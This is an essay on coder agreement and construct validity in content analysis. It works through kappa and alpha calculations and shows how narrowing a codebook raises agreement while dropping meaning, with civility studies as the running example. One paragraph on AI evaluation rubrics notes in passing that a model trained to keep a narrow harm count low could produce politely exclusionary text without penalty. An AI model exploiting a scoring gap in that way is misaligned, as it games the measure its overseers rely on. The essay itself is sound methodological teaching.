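# Coder reliability and construct validity: what is lost and gained when a codebook narrows a concept

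## What do coder agreement and construct validity measure?

Content analysis is a way of turning texts into data. People read newspaper articles, speeches or online comments and sort them into categories, and researchers then count what falls into each one. Suppose a researcher wants to know how civil the discussion is under a local newspaper's articles about schools, and finds this comment there:

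> Thank you all for such a thoughtful discussion. With great respect to everyone here, I don't believe immigrants should have any say in how we run our schools. I wish them well.

Two readers can both understand a comment correctly and still disagree about whether it is civil. For example, a comment may be courteous throughout even though its writer wants to shut a whole group out of a public decision. A reader who thinks of civility as good manners will call it civil, while one who thinks of civility as treating other people as equal participants will not. Researchers who separate civility from politeness do so because of cases like this one.

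If each reader judged the comments by taste, the totals would depend on who did the reading. The researcher therefore writes a codebook, a document with definitions, decision rules and examples, for the coders, the people who assign the labels. If coders who work separately give the same comments the same labels, that is some evidence that the labels depend on the comments and the codebook rather than on the individual coder. Content analysts use this intercoder agreement to estimate reliability, the consistency of a measurement. Construct validity is whether the labels actually measure civility. Coders can easily agree on labels that don't. Under the rule "label a comment uncivil if it contains an insult or a swear word", almost any pair of coders would agree that the comment about immigrants is civil.

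### From a concept to a score

In political science, Adcock and Collier (2001), in *Measurement Validity*, divided measurement into four levels. The first is the background concept, everything people associate with a word. For civility, that would include good manners, restraint, willingness to listen, and respect for other people's standing in the discussion. The second is the systematized concept, the explicit definition a researcher adopts, such as "a comment is uncivil if it attacks a person or denies a group's right to take part". The third level contains the indicators, which are the observable signs and the procedure for scoring them. Most of a codebook belongs at this level. The fourth level contains the scores themselves. Researchers can also work backward through the levels, because odd-looking scores may lead them to repair the indicators or rethink the definition.

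Part of the concept can be lost at each step, and it matters which step. Suppose the researcher's definition covers denying a group's right to take part, but the codebook lists only insults, threats and swearing. A coder who follows the codebook will label the comment about immigrants "civil", which is wrong by the researcher's own definition. *A Shared Standard for Valid Measurement of Generative AI Systems' Capabilities* (2024), which applies the same four levels to AI systems, calls such failures slippage between levels.

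Now suppose the definition itself treats civility as the absence of insults. Then "civil" is the correct score, and Adcock and Collier would not count it as a measurement failure. They hold that validity concerns the relation between the scores and the systematized concept, and that whether the definition does justice to the broader idea is an important but separate question. They separate the two for the practical reason that a contested word has many meanings, and a researcher who checked a measure against all of them would get a different verdict for each. Joseph Schumpeter, for instance, defined democracy as a procedure and deliberately left out its social and economic results. People can dispute that choice without claiming that anyone applied his definition incorrectly.

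The separation helps to locate a disagreement, but it also makes the disagreement a bit too easy to avoid. A researcher can narrow the definition until the codebook fits it, show that the codebook measures the narrower concept well, and still use the original term in the article's title. However, Adcock and Collier ask researchers to defend their definition with specific arguments tied to the study's purpose, so the narrowing should at least be explicit.

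Indicators also differ in how much the coder has to infer. Manifest content is what is visible in a text, such as the words "with great respect". Latent content is what a reader must work out, such as the view that immigrants don't count as members of the community. The latent content of this comment is fairly easy to infer. It would be harder to infer if the writer had said that school decisions "are best left to families with roots here". Bernard Berelson's often-cited 1952 definition, quoted in Lombard, Snyder-Duch and Bracken's *Content Analysis in Mass Communication* (2002), restricted content analysis to "the manifest content of communication". Later researchers included latent content as well. Coding it requires coders to draw on their own mental schemas, and Lombard and colleagues cite the argument that this makes it more important to show that different coders reach the same judgement.

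### Calculating agreement

Intercoder agreement is stricter than correlation. If two coders rate comments from 1 to 5 and one always rates them one point higher than the other, their ratings correlate perfectly, but the coders never agree. Lombard and colleagues explain that content analysis is concerned with whether coders give exactly the same rating to the same item.

The simplest measure is percent agreement, the number of items on which the coders agree divided by the total. Take 100 comments and two coders:

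| | Coder B: uncivil | Coder B: civil | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Coder A: uncivil** | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| **Coder A: civil** | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| **Total** | 50 | 50 | 100 |

Two coders who agree on 80 of 100 comments have an observed agreement of 0.80. But if they tossed coins to choose between two categories, without reading the comments, they would still agree on about half. With three equally likely categories, random coders would agree on only a third, so chance inflates percent agreement more when a codebook has fewer categories.

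Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed in 1960, corrects for this:

κ = (Aₒ − Aₑ) / (1 − Aₑ)

Here Aₒ is observed agreement and Aₑ is the agreement to expect by chance. To find Aₑ, look at how often each coder used each label. Both coders said "uncivil" half the time. If they had handed out labels at those rates with no regard to the comments, both would have said "uncivil" on 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 of them and both would have said "civil" on another 0.25. Chance agreement is therefore 0.50, and

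κ = (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.60.

The coders achieved 60% of the agreement possible beyond chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and negative values mean agreement worse than chance.

Krippendorff's alpha, named after the communication scholar Klaus Krippendorff, starts from disagreement instead:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

where Dₒ is the observed disagreement and Dₑ the disagreement to expect by chance. For two coders and two categories, Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, gives a short form: α = 1 − (n − 1) × o₀₁ / (n₀ × n₁). In the example n is 200 (two labels for each of 100 comments), o₀₁ is the 20 comments on which the coders differ, and n₀ and n₁ are the 100 "civil" and 100 "uncivil" labels. Alpha comes out at 1 − (199 × 20) / (100 × 100), or 0.602, practically the same as kappa.

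Kappa and alpha diverge when coders use the labels at different rates. Kappa estimates chance agreement from each coder's own label rates, while alpha pools all the coders' labels. Hayes and Krippendorff (2007), in *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*, object that kappa can therefore rise because of a systematic difference between coders, which ought to count against reliability. Artstein and Poesio (2008), in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, also prefer the pooled approach for testing reliability, but they find that the choice seldom matters much. In one of their examples, two coders label 100 utterances, and one uses a label 40 times while the other uses it 30 times. Kappa is 0.348, and Scott's pi, a pooled coefficient nearly identical to alpha, is 0.341.

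Deciding which disagreements count as serious makes a bigger difference. On an ordered scale, alpha can treat a near miss as a smaller error than a large miss. In an example from Hayes and Krippendorff, five observers use 40 newspaper articles about an election to rate the challenger's prospects on a four-point scale from sure loser to likely winner. For the same ratings, alpha is 0.76 if near misses count for less and 0.48 if every mismatch counts the same.

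Agreement is most confusing when a category is rare, as incivility often is, because two coders can agree on most items and still have no shared idea of what belongs in the category. Lombard and colleagues give an example in which each of two coders says "yes" to 90 of 100 items. They agree on 81 "yes" items and one "no" item, which makes 82% agreement. But chance alone would produce 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, so kappa is zero. If "yes" means "civil", each coder called ten comments uncivil, but only one comment was called uncivil by both. Artstein and Poesio show that when one category is very rare and disagreements are few, kappa is roughly the share of one coder's rare labels that the other coder repeats.

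Content analysts usually use cutoffs from Krippendorff's 1980 textbook, by which an alpha of 0.80 or more is good and one between 0.667 and 0.80 allows tentative conclusions. These cutoffs are conventions, not mathematical results, and Krippendorff was more careful about them than many of the people who cite him. As Artstein and Poesio point out, he offered the lower cutoff very cautiously, and he later called even 0.80 "a pretty low standard". Many medical researchers use a more lenient scale by Landis and Koch, on which 0.60 marks the border between "moderate" and "substantial" agreement. The worked example above would therefore fail in content analysis but might well pass in a medical journal.

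Sampling error also makes the cutoffs harder to apply. For the election articles, Hayes and Krippendorff put the 95% confidence interval for alpha at 0.71 to 0.81. They estimate a 95% chance that the true value is below 0.80 but only about a 1% chance that it is below 0.70, so whether the data seem reliable enough depends on which cutoff the researcher chose.

A high coefficient is evidence about the codebook only if the coders worked alone, from written rules that nobody changed during coding. Artstein and Poesio warn that long-time collaborators may agree because they know what the study is for. Coders who discuss the hard cases and then vote produce a consensus rather than independent agreement. A low coefficient alone doesn't show whether a coder was careless, a rule was vague, or the coders validly disagreed because the text supports more than one reading.

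### What construct validity adds

*Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) is the classic statement of construct validity. An employer who wants to predict job performance can compare test scores with later performance, without needing to know what the test measures. Anxiety and civility have no such criterion. They are constructs, which researchers can't observe directly and must infer from signs. Where no single criterion is good enough, researchers have to gather indirect evidence from several sources and check whether it fits together. Cronbach and Meehl wrote about attributes of people, and content analysts apply the idea to texts.

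Their example is an imaginary test, X, whose scores correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they learn that they have failed an exam. X might measure proneness to anxiety, but it might equally measure academic ambition. The investigator then finds that X also correlates with fraternity brothers' ratings of how tense a person is (0.45) and with an established anxiety scale (0.68), but has almost no correlation with social class or career aims. Given these results, the anxiety theory looks reasonable and the ambition theory looks weak.

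Researchers could test a civility codebook in the same way. Comments labeled "uncivil" should be more common among those that moderators removed, and they should make the people they target more likely to leave the discussion. The labels shouldn't simply follow the length of a comment or the dialect of its writer. But a perfect match with any of these would be suspicious. Cronbach and Meehl remark that an intelligence test item that correlated 0.95 with age among schoolchildren "would surely be suspect", since it would hardly be measuring anything except age. A codebook whose labels matched the moderators' decisions exactly would probably be measuring the moderation policy.

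Agreement can still be evidence of validity. Cronbach and Meehl give the example of the thermometer. People first judged temperature by how hot things felt, and although the expansion of mercury doesn't resemble that feeling, it tracked what people felt, and different observers read it the same way. It also made other regularities clearer (samples of the same material melted at nearly the same reading), and the kinetic theory of heat eventually explained why it worked. By then, people no longer checked the thermometer against touch, and a narrow, reliable instrument had rightly replaced a vague impression. Agreement between observers was one of four kinds of evidence for the thermometer. Coders applying a list of swear words agree, but the list's defenders would still need to supply the other three.

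*Validity of Psychological Assessment* (Messick, 1995) describes two main ways a measure can fail. Construct underrepresentation means that the measure is too narrow and misses important parts of the construct. A civility codebook that covers only insults and swearing has this fault, so it misses the comment about immigrants. Construct-irrelevant variance means that the scores also reflect something outside the construct. Messick's example is a test of subject knowledge with wording so difficult that poor readers get lower marks than their knowledge deserves. The same codebook has this fault too, because it gives a low civility score to two friends who curse at each other affectionately. Irrelevant variance can also make scores too high, as when a musician is asked to sight-read a piece he has already practised. A commenter who has mastered phrases like "with great respect" has a similar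 advantage.

A codebook can include something irrelevant to the construct, or leave part of the construct out, without lowering kappa or alpha. Messick describes the irrelevant part as excess *reliable* variance. Coders who count swear words will count them consistently, whether or not swearing has anything to do with civility, and their consistency raises the coefficient. Coders never judge the parts of the construct that the codebook leaves out, so those parts can't produce disagreement.

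What counts as irrelevant depends on the construct, and people argue about it. Skill at explaining mathematics might be irrelevant in a test of mathematical knowledge, but it is part of the broader "mathematical power" that American mathematics teachers set out as a goal. Messick therefore treats validity as a property of how a score is interpreted, not of the test. The labels from the swear-word codebook are valid if the researcher reports them as a count of comments with insults and swearing, but their validity is doubtful if the researcher calls them a measure of civility.

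In his 1980 writing on content analysis, Krippendorff held that reliability is necessary for validity but doesn't guarantee it. If labels change with the coder, they aren't much evidence about the text. But coders can also be consistently wrong, just as two witnesses to an event may share the same prejudice, a comparison Artstein and Poesio use. Adcock and Collier note that some methodologists don't consider reliability necessary and count unreliable scores as valid so long as the errors are random and cancel out on average.

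Krippendorff also named semantical validity, which applies especially to the study of texts. It is the degree to which the analyst's categories match the meanings a text has for people in its own setting, such as its writers or readers. For the comment about immigrants, this means finding out how people in that discussion, including immigrant parents, understood it. If those parents saw it as a polite attempt to shut them out, a codebook that classifies it as friendly has low semantical validity, even if every coder classifies it that way.

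Developers now use labels and scoring rules of the same kind to evaluate and train language models. The codebook is often a rubric, a list of criteria that another language model uses to score a model's responses. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that annotation guidelines, classifiers and scoring rules for AI systems are measurement instruments in the social scientist's sense and need the same scrutiny. High agreement is not enough here either. Artstein and Poesio describe simulations by Reidsma and Carletta in which agreement coefficients were poor predictors of how well a learning algorithm would do with the labels. Wallach and colleagues take the example of measuring text that demeans social groups. They begin with a broad definition, which includes text that threatens "people's sense of security or dignity", and turn it into countable patterns, such as comparing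 a group to an animal, an object or a disease. They imagine that a colleague might then notice that the patterns miss common slurs. The comment about immigrants doesn't fit any of those patterns either, although it arguably fits the broad definition, and a model trained to keep the count low could write it without penalty.

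## How does tightening a codebook raise agreement, and what does it leave out?

Researchers who end up measuring civility with a list of insults usually start with a fuller definition, find that their coders disagree, and revise the codebook until the coders agree. Even when each revision is sensible on its own, the final codebook can cover much less than the definition did.

### The revision cycle

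*Achieving Reliability*, a textbook chapter on coding verbal data, describes the usual procedure. A second coder applies the draft codebook to a sample without seeing the first coder's labels, and the researcher makes a table comparing the categories each coder chose. Disagreements tend to cluster in a few cells. The researcher reads the passages in those cells, works out what confused the coders, and adds a rule or an example. In one project, coders kept disagreeing about sentences containing "you", so the researcher wrote a rule for which uses belonged in which category.

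The coders then try again on new passages, since they would gradually memorize the right answers to repeated ones. Two to four rounds are normal. For the final test, a coder who had no part in the revisions labels at least a tenth of the data.

Repeated testing can make a codebook look better than it is if researchers report only the best result. Conry-Murray, Waltzer and colleagues (2024), in *Validity and Transparency in Quantifying Open-Ended Data*, simulated groups of mediocre coders whose kappa as a group averaged 0.64. The best pair reached a kappa of 0.70 in more than 30% of groups of four and in 52% of groups of six.

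Many disagreements come from careless wording, and a rule that clears them up brings both coders closer to what the researcher meant. But even in an honest cycle, the researcher rereads only the passages on which the coders differ. If both coders miss an uncivil comment, it counts as an agreement and nobody looks at it again. A rule that makes both coders miss the comment therefore has the same effect on the coefficient as a rule that teaches both to recognize it. The new coder at the end doesn't help with this, because that coder works from the same rules.

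The example of the 100 comments shows how large the loss can be. Under the original codebook each coder called 50 comments uncivil, they agreed on 80 of the 100, and kappa was 0.60. Suppose the researcher notices that most of the disputed comments contain no insults, and replaces the definition with a list of insults to look for. The coders now produce this table:

| | Coder B: listed insult | Coder B: no listed insult | Total |
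|---|---|---|---|
| **Coder A: listed insult** | 10 | 1 | 11 |
| **Coder A: no listed insult** | 1 | 88 | 89 |
| **Total** | 11 | 89 | 100 |

Observed agreement is 0.98. Chance agreement is 0.11 × 0.11 + 0.89 × 0.89, or about 0.804, so

κ = (0.98 − 0.804) / (1 − 0.804) ≈ 0.90.

That level of agreement would satisfy almost any journal. But suppose a large panel of readers judges the same comments and finds 50 of them uncivil, including all 11 that Coder A flagged under the tightened codebook. Coder A has then found only 22% of the uncivil comments. At least 38 of the rest are among the 88 comments that both coders passed over, where they help to raise the agreement. If 45 of the 50 comments that Coder A flagged under the old codebook were among the panel's 50, Coder A found 90% of the uncivil comments with that codebook, at a kappa of 0.60.

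These numbers are invented, but a real study could show the same pattern because kappa measures how well coders agree with each other, not whether they found the comments the code was meant to identify. In this example, a researcher who used the listed insults to estimate incivility would put it at 11% of the comments, less than a quarter of the panel's 50%.

### When a text supports more than one reading

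Baden, Boxman-Shabtai and colleagues (2023) argue in *Meaning multiplicity and valid disagreement in textual measurement* that some disagreement between coders comes from the text itself, and that researchers who eliminate it lose information. They describe three sources of this disagreement: ambiguity, polysemy and interchangeability. Content analysts usually treat disagreement as error, caused either by a coder's idiosyncratic way of applying the rules or by a slip.

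They call a text ambiguous when it contains too little information to settle the code. In one of their projects, coders recorded which candidate each tweet expected to win an election. During the 2020 campaign, the columnist Thomas Friedman wrote, "Trump's going to get re-elected, isn't he?" The statement predicts a Trump victory, but the question at the end makes the prediction less certain. One coder could reasonably record a predicted win and another a possible defeat.

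The usual remedy is to keep only manifest signs, so that coders record a prediction only if the writer makes it outright. Agreement rises because coders no longer have to infer anything, but they also stop recording anything hedged or implied. People hedge when a plain statement might get them into trouble. In Baden's earlier study of conspiracy theories in news comments, only a tiny fraction of the posts referred to one unambiguously. Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, for instance, one commenter only wondered whether it wasn't strange that doctors and nurses hadn't been infected and died. A codebook limited to explicit claims will therefore undercount a view most where people have the best reasons to disguise it. The writer of the comment about immigrants also has such a reason if the newspaper's moderators delete insults.

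*Taming our wild data* (Van Enschot, Spooren and colleagues, 2024) describes the same problem in research on sarcasm. Some computational linguists have identified sarcasm by searching for phrases such as "Yeah right". Coders can find the phrase with near-perfect agreement, but they miss sarcasm expressed without it. They may also miscode sincere uses of the phrase, since "Gerald Ford was a great president. Yeah right" is more likely to be sincere if a Republican says it.

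Researchers can also deal with ambiguity by telling coders whose perspective to read from. In the conspiracy study, the instructions could tell coders to read like a paranoid person who sees conspiracies wherever possible, or like a mainstream reader who notices only blunt references. Coders will agree more often because they are answering the same question, but that question is now how one imagined reader would take the text rather than what the text supports. Researchers seldom check whether real readers of that kind would take it that way. Coders told to read "as a newcomer to the discussion" could easily code the comment about immigrants the opposite way from coders told to read "as an immigrant parent". Baden and colleagues accept a fixed perspective when the study is about a particular audience, as long as the researchers document and justify it.

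Polysemy is the opposite problem, where a text has several meanings at once. A TikTok video showed Palestinian protesters with a sign that read "We cannot breathe since 1948", which echoes the last words of George Floyd, the Black American whom Minneapolis police murdered in 2020. Coders can easily agree that the video criticizes Israel. It is harder to say whether they should also code it as criticizing the United States, or whether citing 1948, the year of Israel's independence, denies Israel's right to exist.

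Coders who can give the video only one label record its most prominent meaning and discard the rest. Krippendorff rejected that practice in a 2016 article with Richard Craggs and proposed that coders tick every category that applies. This preserves the separate meanings but loses what arises from combining them, which in the video is the parallel between Palestinians and Black Americans. Coders also have to make more decisions, and they are much less reliable at deciding whether a category applies than at choosing among its values. Some researchers add a category such as "ambivalent", which tends to improve the reliability coefficient but removes the most complicated texts from the analysis. The comment about immigrants is also polysemic. It is courteous and it excludes people, so a coder who can choose only "civil" or "uncivil" has to ignore either the courtesy or the exclusion.

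Interchangeability arises when a statement's meaning is clear but the codebook allows two correct ways to record it. In 2020 the politician Stacey Abrams tweeted that if everyone could vote, Trump "will likely not win". Coders had to enter an outcome and a probability separately. One coder could enter a likely defeat and another an unlikely win, and the coefficient would count two disagreements even though both had understood the tweet. The researchers added a tie-break rule that attached the "not" to the probability, which made the tweet an unlikely win. Such rules raise agreement, but predictions that mean the same thing can then get different codes because of small differences in wording. As the rules accumulate, coders also start making mistakes about which one takes precedence.

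This is probably the least damaging of the three, since a researcher can decide after coding that a likely defeat and an unlikely win are the same prediction. But it is a side effect of splitting a concept into parts, a very common change to codebooks that usually raises agreement because each decision becomes simpler. Van Enschot and colleagues discuss a study of book reviews in which coders had to choose among fifteen characteristics of novels. They suggest that a series of fourteen yes-or-no decisions would have given the coders a better chance of agreeing, though they didn't test this. Splitting can lose the relation between the parts. Coders might correctly record that the comment about immigrants has polite wording, mentions a group and takes a position on school policy, but none of those codes would show that the writer uses the politeness to make the exclusion acceptable.

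The three problems can occur together. The economist Paul Krugman wrote that it would be "almost impossible for Trump to win reelection legitimately". The word "legitimately" left it unclear whether he expected Trump to win by other means. Baden and colleagues count at least five defensible ways to code that statement on two variables.

They call this kind of disagreement valid because it is repeatable and comes from the text. A biased coder deviates in the same direction across texts, and random slips follow no pattern, but valid disagreement recurs when new coders read the same text. If half of one panel reads Friedman's tweet as a prediction of victory and half of the next panel does too, the split is a fairly stable property of the tweet.

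I think this argument is right in principle, but it needs a qualification.

 

A badly worded rule would also make every new pair of coders disagree on the same texts, so repeated disagreement doesn't prove that both readings are sound. Someone still has to read the disputed passages and judge. The researchers also take their examples from their own projects and don't estimate how much of the disagreement in ordinary studies is valid.

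### Leaving out hard cases and failing categories

Researchers can keep the definition and still raise agreement by changing which items and categories count. One study in van Enschot and colleagues used a dictionary that scores adjectives for subjectivity from 0 to 1. The researchers called adjectives below 0.20 objective and those above 0.70 subjective, and excluded everything in between as ambiguous. This allows a comparison of clear cases, but the findings may not hold for the adjectives in the middle. A civility study that excluded ambiguous comments would probably lose most of the veiled incivility.

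Christine Liebrecht handled the problem more carefully in a study of intensified language. She analyzed the items on which both coders agreed, then repeated the analysis with each coder's full set, and drew firm conclusions only when all the results were consistent.

Merging categories also raises agreement. When coders in a multilingual study sorted the relations between clauses into four broad types, they agreed more than 90% of the time. Agreement fell to between 60% and 72% when they had to separate, for example, causes from conditions, and to between 39% and 53% for the finest distinctions. If the research question concerns only the broad types, merging the finer ones loses no information the study needs. But a civility researcher who merges "excludes a group" with "disagrees strongly" can no longer tell incivility from strong disagreement.

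Some of the gain from such changes comes without any improvement in the coders' judgment. Conry-Murray and colleagues simulated two mediocre coders who used three categories and had a kappa of about 0.65. Combining two of the categories raised kappa to 0.71. Adding a trivial category has a larger effect. When a quarter of the items were easy matches, such as blank responses that both coders label "missing", coders who otherwise guessed at random had a kappa of 0.30 instead of 0. If they guess among four equally likely categories, they agree on all the blanks and on a quarter of the rest, which makes 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.44. Chance agreement is only about 0.20, so kappa is about 0.29. A default rule such as "if in doubt, code as civil" also raises agreement, because coders put doubtful items in the same category whether or not they belong there.

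When other fixes fail, researchers often drop the category that coders couldn't agree on. Suppose a civility codebook has codes for insults, threats, swearing and denying people's standing in the discussion, and only the last falls short of the reliability cutoff. If researchers drop it, the remaining codes are all reliable, and the article can still have "incivility" in its title. Baden and colleagues fear that this happens across whole fields, as researchers code what is easy, such as topics or positive and negative sentiment, and present it as a stand-in for frames or opinions. *Achieving Reliability* likewise warns against favoring content that outsiders can interpret easily over content that may matter more. It advises researchers, as a last resort, to describe and illustrate the difficult category as well as they can and give up on high agreement for it.

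### Two tests of stricter instructions

Pastor and Oostdijk (2026), in *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse*, recorded agreement while they developed their rules for labeling enthymemes, which are arguments with an unstated premise or conclusion. For example, someone who refuses a Covid vaccine because she wants to have babies one day leaves out the premise that vaccines cause infertility. Three master's students labeled 156 tweets in four sets and met after each set to discuss the results.

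Alpha for whether a tweet contained an enthymeme was 0.018 on the first set, hardly better than chance. From the second set on, the students had to write out each argument's premises and conclusion and identify the pattern of reasoning. Before the third set, the researchers limited the task to unstated content that was controversial and concerned Covid-19 or immigration, and they provided a list of subtopics and examples. Alpha reached 0.454 on that set but fell to 0.310 on the fourth, which the researchers attribute mainly to one student whose work deteriorated in streaks. Yet that student and another had a kappa of 0.746 on the fourth set, so high agreement between two coders did not guarantee good work.

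One constraint, writing out the argument, made the students show how they had read a tweet but didn't by itself rule out any topic. The other, the limit on content, narrowed the category. Under the final guidelines, coders label a tweet "none" if its missing premise is politically neutral or if a reader would have to supply more than one substantive missing step. Many such tweets would be enthymemes in the ordinary sense. The researchers restricted the category because they wanted to study persuasion on controversial subjects, so their labels don't give a count of enthymemes in general. It is also impossible to say how much each constraint contributed to agreement, because the students were gaining practice and every set contained different tweets.

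Paul Röttger and colleagues (2022) ran a more controlled comparison in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*. They randomly assigned 60 people to three groups of 20, and all three groups labeled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not hateful. The first group answered whether they personally felt that a post was hateful. The second used detailed guidelines to judge whether it met the criteria for hate speech. The third answered the same question as the second, but with only a short definition. Agreement (kappa) was 0.20 for the personal judgments, 0.78 with the detailed guidelines and 0.15 with the short definition.

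Since the posts were the same and the groups were random, the detailed guidelines very likely caused the difference. Asking people to apply criteria didn't raise agreement until they had specific rules. The 0.78 shows that 20 people could apply one view of hate speech consistently, not that this group was better at recognizing it. Their own views, which the open question brought out, differed a great deal. Röttger and colleagues consider both approaches legitimate and ask people who build datasets to choose between them deliberately. Detailed rules suit a company that wants to enforce a policy, and open questions suit a researcher who wants to know how beliefs vary.

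Pastor and Oostdijk also tested whether disagreement was useful for training a model. A model that learned from probabilities reflecting the annotators' disagreement found 71% of the enthymemes in a test set, compared with 61% for one that learned from majority labels. The test set had only 149 tweets, and the two models also differed in their training objective, so the result is suggestive at best.

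### Agreement through unwritten habits

Coders also learn outside the codebook, by discussing difficult items, hearing what the researcher thinks, and developing shortcuts. Coders who pick up the same habits will agree, but those habits may have little to do with the concept. Tony Hak and Ton Bernts raised this problem in their 1996 article "Coder Training: Theoretical Training or Practical Socialization?"

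Van Enschot and colleagues note that intensively trained coders tend to agree more, but ask whether they are still studying the phenomenon or have learned a superficial "trick". Civility coders might learn, for example, that the researcher nearly always calls a comment uncivil if it has an exclamation mark. Conry-Murray and colleagues point out that coders can also agree because they share a misunderstanding, and suggest comparing each coder with an expert. The comparison helps only if the expert understands the concept better than the coders do.

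The main phase of the enthymeme project shows how much agreement can depend on who does the coding. The guidelines were fixed by then, yet alpha for the three labels ranged from 0.218 to 0.753 across batches of about 185 tweets, so the written rules alone clearly didn't determine how far people agreed. One trio of annotators scored 0.693 and 0.753, while another scored 0.218 and 0.280. Pastor and Oostdijk attribute most of the variation to the make-up of the teams, but that can't be the whole explanation, since a third trio ranged from 0.324 to 0.544 across its three batches. The most successful trio may have shared unwritten habits, or its members may simply have been more careful.

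A partial safeguard is to train coders only on what is in the codebook and to give the final test to a new coder, as *Achieving Reliability* recommends. If agreement then drops sharply, part of the earlier agreement probably depended on things nobody had written down.

### How much agreement should researchers demand?

Krippendorff makes a strong case for high agreement. In a 2016 article that Baden and colleagues quote, he argued that researchers need to measure agreement among independent replications to estimate whether they can trust their data. Without that test, a researcher could call any disagreement a rich interpretation, and readers could not tell insight from carelessness.

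The best-known reply to that article is Feng and Zhao's *Do Not Force Agreement* (2016). They criticize Krippendorff's definition of reliability and his alpha coefficient. Despite the title, they don't object to codebooks that push coders toward agreement. They define intercoder reliability as the coders' ability to give consistent results, whereas Krippendorff had come to define reliability as the ability to rely on the data. They also argue that coders guess more when a task is hard, so a coefficient should subtract more for chance on hard tasks. In their studies, alpha subtracted more on easy tasks than on hard ones.

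If they are right, a low alpha may lead researchers to tighten a codebook that coders were already applying well. But high raw agreement on an easy-looking task can also be no better than chance, as in the earlier example of two coders who agreed on 82 of 100 items and had a kappa of zero. Replacing alpha wouldn't solve the problem of the missing comments either, because no coefficient that only compares coders with each other can detect them.

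Potter and Levine-Donnerstein (1999), in *Rethinking Validity and Reliability in Content Analysis*, proposed different standards for manifest content and two kinds of latent content, pattern and projective. The meaning of pattern content is in the text, and coders have to recognize it from a combination of cues, whereas they judge projective content using their own mental schemas. An expert can supply the right answers for manifest and pattern content, but the better standard for projective content is what people generally perceive. On this view, a researcher can reasonably expect near-perfect agreement on whether a comment contains "with great respect", but should be suspicious of agreement that high on whether it makes immigrants feel unwelcome.

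The proposal makes sense, although researchers could use it to excuse poor work by calling their category projective. Baden and colleagues offer a stricter alternative that keeps the usual thresholds but stops counting disagreement as error where researchers can show that it is valid. Researchers would then have to produce the disputed texts and defend both readings.

Readers seldom have enough information to judge. Conry-Murray and colleagues examined 200 articles from four psychology journals that involved coding open-ended material. Of these, 79% reported how they had assessed agreement, but only 36% provided a coding manual, and only 23% provided one with enough detail. In most cases, a reader could see that the coders agreed but not exactly what they had agreed on. Hammer and Berland argue that researchers should treat codes as claims about the data, not as the data themselves, and should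 report how often coders disagreed and about what.

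## What happened when researchers coded civility and respect?

Several teams have coded online political discussion for civility, though they don't all define it the same way. They published coder agreement figures for each form of civility, so readers can see what each codebook kept and left out.

### Manners and democratic standing

In *Democracy online*, Papacharissi (2004) argued that researchers had confused civility with politeness. Politeness is etiquette, while civility is "respect for the collective traditions of democracy", so a heated and even insulting argument can be civil. In one of the article's examples, a driver who cuts someone off on the highway is rude but does no lasting harm to the common good.

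The study used 268 messages from 20 discussion threads in ten political newsgroups, an early kind of internet message board. Two coders classified a message as uncivil if the answer to any of three questions was yes. Did the writer threaten democracy, for instance by proposing to overthrow a democratic government by force? Did the writer apply a stereotype, whether a mild label such as "liberal" or a slur? Did the writer threaten other people's rights, such as their freedom to speak?

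For politeness, the coders used a list from research on manners in the US Congress. It covered name-calling, aspersions (words such as "reckless" or "un-American"), synonyms for "liar", hyperbole, refusals to cooperate, disparaging words for the way someone talks, and vulgarity. They put sarcasm, writing in capitals and other less overt rudeness into a category called "other".

The coders found 59 impolite messages and 38 uncivil ones, and 80 messages that were at least one of the two, so only 17 were both. If Papacharissi had used the impoliteness list to look for incivility, it would have caught only 17 of the 38 uncivil messages, and 42 of the 59 messages it flagged would have been civil. This mismatch would not have shown up in the reliability figures, which were 0.89 for impoliteness and 0.91 for incivility.

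Papacharissi worried most about the 21 messages that were polite but uncivil, about 8% of the sample. One was a long white-supremacist manifesto with no rude words. In another, the writer calmly argued that gay people were not entitled to the same things as everyone else. People who had been impolite often apologized later in the thread, while those who had been uncivil never took anything back. This suggests that the two codes measure different things, and it is the kind of indirect evidence Cronbach and Meehl asked for. However, it comes from Papacharissi's own reading of the threads, not from a count.

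The civility questions are surely too broad. A coder who follows them literally has to call a message uncivil if it describes someone as a liberal. This hardly affected the results, because only one message in the sample contained a stereotype that wasn't meant to offend.

### Codebooks about tone

Kevin Coe, Kate Kenski and Stephen Rains dropped the distinction between civility and politeness in *Online and Uncivil?* (2014), an influential study of comments on a local newspaper's website. They defined incivility as an unnecessarily disrespectful tone, and their coders looked for five forms: name-calling, aspersions against an idea or a plan, accusations of lying, vulgarity, and disparaging remarks about how someone communicates. They coded more than 6,400 comments and found about one in five uncivil. Frequent commenters were more civil than occasional ones, and uncivil commenters were as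 likely as civil ones to support their claims with evidence. That last result fits Papacharissi's view that rude people can still take part in the argument.

The five forms leave out sarcasm, capitals, stereotypes and threats to people's rights. The agreement figures that Esau (2021) collected in *Impoliteness (Hate Speech/Incivility)*, for a database of content-analysis variables, don't suggest that Coe and colleagues dropped these because coders couldn't agree on them, although that would fit the argument of the previous sections. Coe and colleagues kept aspersion with an alpha of only 0.61, below even the lower of the usual cutoffs, so a low figure didn't disqualify a code. Two later studies coded sarcasm with better agreement than that.

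The explanation for threats to rights is simpler. The definition is about tone, and a person can politely propose taking away other people's rights. In Adcock and Collier's terms, the narrowing happened in the systematized concept, before anyone wrote an indicator or tested a coder.

Ian Rowe's *Civility 2.0* (2015), which compared comments on *The Washington Post*'s website with comments on its Facebook page, restored the missing half of the concept. Rowe coded incivility and impoliteness separately and defined them more exactly than Papacharissi had. He defined a threat to rights, for example, as a comment that "advocates restricting the rights or freedoms of certain members of society". A coder using that rule would call the comment about immigrants uncivil.

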